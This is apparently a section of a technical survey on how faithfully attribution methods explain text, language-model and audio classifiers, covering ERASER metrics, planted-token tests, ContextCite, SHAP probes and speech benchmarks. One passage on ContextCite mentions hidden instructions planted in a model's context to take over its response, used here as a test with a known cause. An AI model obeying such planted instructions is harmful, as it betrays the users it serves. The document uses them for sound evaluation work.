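### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard masking tests for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let m be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the highest-scoring words. Then

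comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone should nearly preserve it. For "not good" and the class "negative", the values are:

| Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
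| "good" | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

To test a full ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Average comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the average height of the deletion curve at those points, and average sufficiency is the same difference for the insertion curve. Unlike the image tests, both measures stop at half the text and use the same method to remove words.

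On all five datasets where the classifier used BERT, LIME did better on both measures than gradients or attention (the weights a network uses to combine information from different words). On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. But attention agreed best with the words people had marked, so the most plausible scores were not the most faithful by this test. LIME may have had an advantage because it computes its scores by deleting words.

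### Training on text with gaps

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain one of its decisions, a program replaces the word with BERT's mask token. The model never encountered that token while learning this task, so its output depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. The word's score is the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for the mask token, so the score depends on those factors too.

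One study compared five ways of removing words by applying each to random words in the input and measuring how much accuracy fell. Replacing the words with the mask token, or blocking the network's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more. This larger drop may come from new evidence in the likely words, such as "good" where the review said "bad", rather than from the filled-in texts being more unusual for the model.

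Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words from the start. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once intact and once with only 5% to 50% of its words. This reduced accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

Many explanations then scored worse. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations from a simple random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it has never learned to handle. A good score on an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect how the model reacts to missing words.

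Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score. Using about 1,000 model passes per explanation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more efficient search did even better. But like Ra-NEM, these methods directly optimize the test score, so their better scores are weak evidence of faithfulness.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* later objected that making masked text familiar to the model removes one flaw but gives no reason to trust the scores. The remedy also requires retraining the model itself, so it can't be used to explain a model that is already deployed, whereas F-Fidelity fine-tunes only a copy.

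### Planting words

Bastings and colleagues planted the answer in the data instead. They added artificial examples to real datasets by inserting invented tokens into existing texts and letting those tokens determine the label. They used three rules:

- **Single token:** one token gives the label.
- **Token in context:** the token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the order of two tokens gives the label.

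They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts with planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that appeared at the top of each ranking, averaged over three datasets and three rules. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

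| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average of the slopes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient found almost every planted token in BERT, but the average of the same gradient missed more than half. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single planted tokens in long film reviews, the method found 99% with BERT's mask token as the baseline and 28% with its padding token, which normally fills unused space. A method that found single tokens could still miss tokens when there were two. In the LSTM, gradient × input found all the planted tokens when they appeared singly, but only 35% in long reviews when the context mattered.

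These results explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found single planted words in BERT only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to averaging the slopes.

As with planted cues in images, the result doesn't depend on how a model reacts to gaps. But the test only measures whether a method can find one or two tokens that settle the answer. In an ordinary review, many words may contribute a little, and a method that finds a planted token may still divide the credit among those words badly. The length of a gradient has no sign, so it can't show that "good" counts against "negative". Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

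### High scores without better explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that ERASER scores can rise greatly while the explanations stay the same. The scores depend on the model's predictions for texts with words missing, which are easy to distinguish from ordinary texts. A model can therefore behave differently on them without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews.

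On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89. The comprehensiveness of random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME reached on the unmodified model. The paper's encoding explanations, built for EVAL-X, reached 83.7% accuracy with only ten words, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews.

The paper argues that a benchmark is useful only if working to raise its scores leads to real improvements, as lowering error rates did in image recognition. ERASER and EVAL-X do not meet that standard. A leaderboard is especially easy to game if participants submit both the model and its explanations, because they can raise their rank by changing how the model handles missing words. Comparing attribution methods on a fixed model prevents this, though a method can still choose words to score well on the test, as random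 search does. DeYoung and colleagues were cautious from the start, calling their leaderboard a "results board" and describing how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### When the output is a long text

A classifier returns one probability, but a language model may write several paragraphs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains the probability that the model would write the same words again. Because a language model produces one token at a time, this probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the phrase has a probability of 0.36.

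To explain one statement within a longer answer, they keep the question and everything the model wrote before that statement:

p(statement | context, question, answer so far)

The context is the set of documents the user supplied. Keeping the earlier answer lets the model copy from its own text. If it gives a date in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the source document may get little credit for the repetition.

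ContextCite looks for the sources that led to a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sources, with every possible set equally likely.
3. Compute the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
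4. Repeat, then fit a line with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores.

For the text "not good" and the class "negative", the same procedure without the penalty gives "not" a score of +1.99 and "good" a score of −0.61. The penalty helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Deleting whole sentences is likely to leave more natural text than deleting single words.

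Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The first deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measures how much the statement's log probability falls. The second, which is close to Sensitivity-n, deletes random sets of sources and computes the rank correlation between the statement's probability and the summed scores of the remaining sources. They ran the tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries.

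With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one source at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so it isn't a safe substitute. The second test suits ContextCite well because the method fits its scores to random deletions. Success there still means that its linear model predicts deletions it wasn't fitted to, which is useful to someone who wants to know what would happen without certain sources.

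Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite where the correct attribution was known. They placed hidden instructions in the context that were designed to take over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked these as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it can find one dominant cause, but attributing a summary that combines several sentences is harder.

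### Comparing methods at the same number of words

Some newer tests treat each word's score as the probability of keeping that word, instead of cutting the ranking at a fixed point. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in 90% of the random trials. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better in this version of the measure), while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089.

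They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first keeps 50% of the words on average and the second 36%. Taking the square roots of the second set makes the two sets identical.

Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve. Sufficiency measures how well the kept words preserve the model's probabilities for the next token, while comprehensiveness measures how far those probabilities move when high-scoring words are more likely to disappear. These are the averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024:

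| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient × input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing blanks out the tokens' internal representations one at a time. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network.

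Grad-ELLM also had the best average comprehensiveness on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while no method was consistently best on sufficiency. But Huang and Chan used these same measures to tune the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses, separately for each dataset and model, and left most of the other methods at their default settings. A lead of 0.004 over attention is therefore weak evidence that Grad-ELLM is the better method.

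More strikingly, random scores had higher average comprehensiveness than at least two real methods on each of the three models. They did worse in ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the two smaller models, where they came last or second to last on deletion and last on insertion. Grad-ELLM came third on deletion and seventh of nine on insertion. Huang and Chan explain that Grad-ELLM spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can change their order, and the ordinary tests use only that order.

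Even when the number of words is controlled, the inputs are still unnatural, because the program replaces missing words with zeros. On BoolQ, one of the smaller models had comprehensiveness values between 1.56 and 2.40, and a value above 1 means that a partly blank prompt changed the output more than a completely blank one. Grad-ELLM has the best average on that model, but value zeroing and attention would be ahead without BoolQ.

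The comparison leaves out LIME, Shapley value estimates and information bottlenecks, so it can't show whether those methods would do better on these models. The results for the transformer version of IBA come from BERT, a much smaller model.

### SHAP on features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied Shapley values to patterns inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, rewrote them as a list of 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. Each number is an internal feature, which may correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

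Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these internal features. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. To test the scores, they changed one feature at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted.

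For the neural probe, SHAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the size of these shifts, and integrated gradients did equally well. Neither predicted the direction of the shifts. The three methods correlated much more strongly with each other (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods was poor evidence of an effect on the model.

However, SHAP explained the probe, while the test measured GPT-2. SHAP can describe the probe correctly and still fail the test if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose the next word. The result is therefore evidence against using a probe's SHAP scores to explain the language model, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe.

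Scores for a single sentence predicted the direction of a change better than scores averaged over many sentences. For the neural probe, among features active in the sentence, the correlation was 0.09 for single-sentence scores and −0.44 for averaged scores. Most of that gap reflects the averages' poor performance, since a correlation of 0.09 is hardly useful. The averages predicted the size of the change better, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08 for single-sentence scores.

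A low correlation could also mean that the test was too crude to detect faithful scores. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed made minimal pairs, sentences that differ by one small edit with a known effect on sentiment. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, so the measurement detected most of the edits but was not reliable.

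They then tested whether the scores could identify the internal features that the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.79 for added words but only 0.52 for deleted ones. The scores for added words also correlated at 0.54 with the features' measured effects. This shows that the test can detect at least some faithfulness, so the low correlations elsewhere are not simply the result of a test that always fails.

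Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects a feature's presence better than its absence, perhaps because deleting a word changes many features slightly. The position of the edits may also matter. The researchers read the internal features at the last token of each sentence, and the added word was always right next to that token, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Deleting words only from the ends of sentences would help separate the two explanations.

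## Evidence from audio, and from one method tested on three kinds of input

A recording is a long list of numbers with no obvious units like the words in a review. At a common rate of 16,000 values per second, a three-second spoken command has 48,000 values, none of which means anything to a listener on its own. Anyone who explains an audio model therefore has to choose what counts as a feature before computing scores.

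### Choosing the features

The raw list of numbers is called the waveform. A spectrogram rearranges the same sound into a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, so a heat map over it can mark a low hum or a high hiss. If a network takes waveforms as input, a program can still score the spectrogram by adding a step before the network that turns the grid back into a waveform. For some speech networks, a third option is to score the output of the first layers, which summarises the sound in steps of about 20 milliseconds (ms).

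The length of the masked stretch matters because neighbouring moments of sound carry much the same information. Suppose a model can recognise "lights" from any half of the word. Masking 10 ms at a time never changes the answer, so every slice scores zero and the scores sum to zero, even though masking the whole word does change the answer. To mask whole words, a program needs to know when each one starts and ends, which alignment software can estimate from the recording and its transcript.

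Early work showed that attribution methods can differ widely on the same recording. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that represents each short frame of sound as 26 numbers. The gradient map put most of the credit on the lowest and highest numbers, and layer-wise relevance propagation put it on the lowest ten. Sampled Shapley values spread it evenly over all 26 but concentrated it at certain times. Markert and colleagues suspected that the even spread came partly from their baseline, the median of all frames that contained letters.

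### No filler is neutral

Silence may not be a neutral baseline for sound, though it seems the natural choice, because a classifier may have learned it as a class of its own. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced entire clips with each of three fillers and recorded the outputs of three sound classifiers. The table gives the usual top class and its average confidence. AST is a transformer and PANNs is an older kind of network.

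| Filler | AST | PANNs | PANNs, trained on masked clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
| Average level at each frequency | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

Each of these fillers can itself affect the classifier's output. If noise replaces the sound of rain, for example, the classifier may treat the noise as more rain, and the rain will seem unimportant.

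García-Peguinho and colleagues also masked parts of 1,100 clips and tracked the scores of all 527 classes at once. They drew a line from the scores for the fully masked clip to those for the original. Between 41% and 77% of the change under partial masks was at right angles to this line, and a method that tracks a single class can't detect that part of the change.

That figure doesn't show that the filler is at fault. For example, suppose a model scores dog and rain independently, and a clip has a dog in the first half and rain in the second. The model's scores for dog and rain are (0, 0) when the clip is masked and (1, 1) for the original. When only the first half is audible, they are (1, 0), and 71% of the change from (0, 0) is at right angles to the line between the masked and original scores, even though both classes respond correctly. The table of fillers is stronger evidence because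 it doesn't depend on this geometry.

### Nine copies of one speech model

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether attribution methods give the same answer when someone retrains the model. They started from wav2vec2, a speech network that had already learned from unlabelled recordings, and trained it further with nine random seeds on each of three tasks:

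- **Gender:** decide whether the speaker had described themselves as male or female.
- **Speaker:** decide which of 40 people is speaking.
- **Intent:** work out the action, object and location in a command such as "turn on the lights in the kitchen". Each of the three has its own score.

Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine copies almost always gave the same answers.

They tested the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and one-at-a-time removal, with silence as the baseline for the last three. To measure reliability, they took the top 20% of features for the same recording in two copies and computed the share that appeared in both lists. If each list has 100 slices and 45 appear in both, the agreement is 0.45. Random lists would have an agreement of about 0.20. Nine copies make 36 pairs, and the results below are medians over those pairs.

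At full resolution, most of the medians were below 0.6. LIME was often barely above chance. Integrated gradients usually did best, but stayed below 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result was about 0.7, on the gender task, when the scores were computed on the output of the first layers, and it varied widely between pairs.

Adding up the scores within 20 ms frames, or averaging them within words, didn't improve agreement. Masking whole words improved it a lot, but only for the intent task. Agreement there was lower for the location than for the action and object, perhaps because commands contain redundant clues to the location. Masking whole words also made it matter less whether the program scored the waveform, the spectrogram or the output of the first layers. No combination was consistently reliable for gender or speaker. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods are generally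 unreliable on speech, except for word-aligned masking on tasks that depend on words.

"Unreliable" here means only that a method's scores disagree between copies of the model. The gradient, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal use no random sampling, so they return the same scores every time they run on the same copy, and any disagreement must come from differences between the copies. Shen and colleagues assume that copies with the same starting point and nearly the same answers rely on the same evidence. This is plausible for commands, where a few words determine the answer. But a speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, so two copies could identify the speaker from different vowels, and their scores would then disagree even if the method were faithful to each copy.

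The low agreement is therefore good evidence against general claims about which sounds such models use, but weaker evidence against an explanation of one particular copy. High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since a method that always marked the longest word would produce perfect agreement. Shen and colleagues also distinguish agreement from faithfulness, and leave faithfulness to later work.

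### Known times and missing frequencies

Tasks where the time of the relevant sound is known make it possible to test more than agreement. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) explained models that detect the word "little", count the kicks in a sequence of drum hits, or recognise speech, music or dogs. They masked random stretches of 100, 300 or 500 ms and ran each model on 3,000 altered copies of a clip. They then computed the explanations with a linear model as in LIME, a version of KernelSHAP, or a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

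The measure was the chance that a slice inside the target sound scored higher than a slice outside it. Random scores would give 0.5. All the methods were well above that, and all were close to 1 on the word "little". The random forest did best on every dataset, which suggests that interactions between stretches of sound matter. Noise worked better as filler for drums, while zeros worked better for speech, music and dogs.

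Bolaños and colleagues used KernelSHAP without its standard rule that the fit must match the model's output for a fully masked clip, because the rule made the results much worse. A likely reason is that a fully masked clip has a sound of its own, as the table of fillers showed.

Bolaños and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the same explanations. For drums, KernelSHAP ranked best on this test but worst when scored against the known times. The known times are an imperfect reference, because a model may use only the loud start of a kick. But when the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's score rose to nearly 1 and the ranking stayed the same. Imprecise times are therefore unlikely to explain the conflict with the deletion test.

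For machine noise, the frequency may matter more than the time. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, studied a network that detects faults in 14 types of machine, such as fans, bearings and toy trains. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, set one band at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's output. They then correlated these changes with the average credit that each method gave to the band:

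| Method | Overall rank correlation | Lowest and highest for a machine type |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours one-at-a-time removal, because that method removes small patches of the spectrogram in the same way that the test removes a whole band. Even so, the method came first on only nine of the 14 machine types.

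The ranking of the other three methods deserves some caution, because the paper describes its reference values in two ways. In one passage, the researchers retrain the network without each band, which would test a different network from the one they explained. Another passage mentions only masking. The printed p-values don't make the ranking easier to trust. For SmoothGrad, a correlation of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000, while one of 0.751 has a p-value of 0.542. If both come from the same number of recordings, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value.

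### Speech recognisers and audio language models

A speech recogniser returns a whole transcript, so an explanation has to link each word to a stretch of sound. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, do this with LEAF-X, which combines the network's attention weights, giving more influence to attention concentrated on a few moments. LEAF-X had a deletion score of 0.45 (lower is better) on Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The next-best method, also based on attention, scored 0.51, and integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

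The lead of 0.06 over the best competing method is about as large as the variation between runs, which Ranjan and colleagues report as 0.03 to 0.07. Their definition of the score is also puzzling. They describe it as the area over the deletion curve, which should be larger when confidence drops faster, yet they treat lower values as better. They call their measures proxies and recommend LEAF-X as an aid to auditing, not as a guarantee.

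Deletion tests on speech may also have a short useful range. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which explains why a speech-to-text model chose one output over another, uses only the first 20% of the deletion curve. Beyond that point the sound was too degraded for the model's output to mean much, and the curve became erratic.

Audio language models that answer written questions about a recording may not use the recording at all. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) tested this by computing Shapley values for words of the question and short windows of sound, then summing their absolute values. Sound accounted for 23% of the total in Qwen-Audio, which answered 44% of questions about music correctly, and 50% in MU-LLaMA, which answered 30% correctly. When Qwen-Audio had to describe the music instead of choosing an answer, sound's share rose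 to 73%.

These shares depend on how the program divides the input. It used as many windows as there were words or word pieces in the text, so a longer question meant shorter windows. Ignoring the signs also turns sampling noise into credit, because two useless windows with estimates of +0.01 and −0.01 add 0.02 to the total instead of 0. Morais and Fuentes name the length of the windows and the choice of filler as open problems. (*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends this kind of accounting to speech recognisers that use both sound and video.)

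A year later, in *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) fixed the windows at 500 ms and built 10-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew when each one occurred. They asked five audio language models yes-or-no questions about which sounds occurred, how often, and in what order. They called an answer grounded if the sounds the question depended on got more credit per second than the clip as a whole.

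Between 67% and 73% of each model's wrong answers were grounded, compared with 69% to 73% of all answers, so the measure hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models often locate the right sound and then misinterpret it, but the criterion may be too easy to meet, since any excess over the average counts. The scores are also noisy, with only about five random orders per question, and they restrict their claims to averages over thousands of questions.

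Scenes built from separate sounds also allow cleaner removal, because leaving out one sound creates no gap. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) gives an example with a creaking door and footsteps. Asked whether a door creaks, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly favoured "present" over "absent" by 3.63 in log probability. Removing the creaks lowered this margin by only 0.75, so the model still answered "present". Removing the footsteps lowered it by 2.75, so the correct answer to the full mixture had depended more on the footsteps than on the door.

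### One score on sound, images and text

All these studies stay with sound, so they can't show whether a method that works on one medium works on another. Gat and colleagues tried this in 2022 with their functional-information score, which averages products of gradients over noise that follows the correlations in the data. They trained one small network for each medium:

| Medium | Data | Network | Accuracy | Filler |
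|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Recordings of 35 spoken commands | Convolutional | 73% | Zeros |
| Images | CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 68% | Black |
| Text | IMDB film reviews | LSTM reading in both directions | 78% | Unknown-word token |

They masked the least important 10% of the features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the network's test accuracy at each step. They reported the area under the resulting curve. A larger area is better, as in other tests that remove the least relevant features first.

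Accuracy has a drawback as a measure of faithfulness, because it compares the network's answers with the correct labels. Suppose a network wrongly calls a negative review positive because of the word "perfect". Under a faithful ranking, "perfect" is masked last, so the network keeps giving the wrong answer, which adds nothing to the accuracy score. Gat and colleagues therefore introduced post-hoc consistency, the share of inputs for which masking leaves the network's answer unchanged. For "not good", masking "good" leaves the answer "negative", which is consistent, while masking "not" changes it to "positive".

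These are the areas for consistency, which one can read roughly as the average percentage of unchanged answers:

| Method | Sound | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional information | 76.28 | 65.06 | 79.36 |
| VarGrad | 49.19 | 64.97 | 71.88 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 39.40 | 58.35 | 76.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 47.22 | 53.83 | 73.89 |

The new score came first on all three kinds of input. It also led in five of the six accuracy comparisons. Each kind of input had two comparisons, one with explanations of the true label and one with explanations of the predicted label. The exception was text with the true label, where VarGrad had 66.30 and the new score had 65.72.

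Gat and colleagues also joined recordings of "right" and "cat" into one clip. The map for "right" highlighted the first half, and the map for "cat" highlighted the second. The correct answer was known in this test, but it is a single example.

The method failed on a transformer. When Gat and colleagues tested four kinds of network on film reviews, both their score and SmoothGrad gave every word in the transformer almost the same value, with differences only in the fifth significant digit. They suspected that attention makes the features too dependent on one another. The failure can't be a general limit of gradients, because Bastings and colleagues used the length of the gradient to find nearly every planted word in BERT. The cause may instead be the noise or the way the numbers in each embedding are combined. The text result in the table comes from an LSTM and doesn't carry over to the transformers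 that later replaced such networks.

### What explains the result on sound

The method leads by 27 points on sound, 3 points on text and 0.09 points on images. The table has no error bars, but the number of test inputs gives some idea of the uncertainty. A tenth of the 105,829 recordings were used for testing, and a gap of 27 points on more than 10,000 recordings can't be due to chance in selecting them. On 10,000 photographs, 0.09 points is about nine photographs per masking step, so the method and VarGrad are practically tied on images. The main comparison used only one network per medium, so it is unknown how much the leads would vary if the networks were retrained.

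The areas aren't comparable across media, because a network that guessed at random after masking would match its original answer about half the time on film reviews but only about 3% of the time on 35 spoken commands. Methods therefore have much more room to differ on sound.

Gat and colleagues suggest that correlations matter more for continuous data, such as sound and images, than for text. The consistency results support this for sound but not for images, where the lead is smallest. They also cite the drop in the score's rank correlation with squared SmoothGrad, from 0.95 without the covariance matrix to 0.13 with it. But a large change in the ranking doesn't necessarily make it more faithful.

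The gain on sound might come partly from smoothing over time, though this is a conjecture. The score multiplies the slope at each moment by a weighted sum of the slopes at moments whose values vary with it. If this gives neighbouring moments similar scores, the test masks whole stretches of the recording and leaves others intact. With a more erratic map, the test would set scattered individual values of the waveform to zero, which would add crackle to the entire recording. Song and colleagues found a similar advantage for blurred maps on images.

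Loudness could have the same effect. If most recordings of a command are nearly silent at the beginning and end, the covariances there are close to zero, and so are the scores, whatever the network does. The test then begins by replacing near-silence with silence, which hardly changes the recording. This too is a conjecture, but three additional maps for the same network would test both ideas:

- **Squared SmoothGrad blurred over time.** If it comes close to 76, smoothing explains most of the gain.
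- **The variance of each moment in the data, without the network.** If it does well, the test rewards loudness.
- **Squared SmoothGrad multiplied by that variance.** This takes loudness into account but leaves out the correlations between moments.

A clear lead over all three would be good evidence that the correlations themselves help. The experiment would also need several trained networks and more than one filler, since filling with zeros may favor a score that ranks quiet moments last. Another version could have every method mask stretches of the same length, which would directly remove the advantage of smooth maps. The original comparison included only SmoothGrad and its two variants, so adding integrated gradients, LIME and a random ranking would show how good 76 is.

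### A later comparison across media

No one seems to have replicated this experiment. The closest later comparison is *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which used the same language model for video, sound, and documents with text and images. Its method adds up the model's attention to each second of a recording, or to each passage or picture, while the model generates its answer, so it needs no extra runs.

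To test a ranking, they hid the highest-scoring parts and measured how far the log probability of the model's own answer fell. They then subtracted the fall from hiding the same number of random parts. For sound, they hid a second by replacing it with silence at the clip's own noise level. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in nats per token, with 20% of a recording or two of 15 document parts hidden:

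| Method | Video | Sound | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 |
| OmniTrace | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |
| The model's own citations | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 |
| Similarity between answer and source | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 |

Results differ more between media than between most methods. On documents, hiding the parts that one-at-a-time removal ranked highest made each token of the answer about 31% less likely than hiding random parts did. On video the figure was 1.6%. Yan and colleagues explain that neighbouring seconds of video look much the same, so hiding some of them removes little information. A small effect on one medium may therefore be due to redundancy in the input rather than a poor attribution method.

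The design avoids several weaknesses of the 2022 experiment by including random controls of equal size, confidence intervals and a wider range of competing methods. But one-at-a-time removal and ContextCite again have an advantage, because they compute their scores with the same kind of hiding that the test uses. For this reason, Yan and colleagues treat the two methods as a practical upper limit.

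They also compared the rankings with passages and pictures that people had marked as evidence. A marked part outranked an unmarked one 83% of the time with OmniTrace and 72% of the time with one-at-a-time removal. Again, the more plausible ranking did not do best when the researchers intervened on the input, since one-at-a-time removal had the larger effect on the model's answers.

OmniTrace's results on documents depended heavily on the model. Its settings came from tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where it achieved 95% of the effect of one-at-a-time removal. With the same settings, it achieved only about 25% on MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from another family. Learning a separate weight for each part of that model's attention raised the figure to 96%, but this required many runs with parts of the input hidden. An experiment that tests only one network for each medium therefore can't show whether its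 results differ because of the network or because of the medium.
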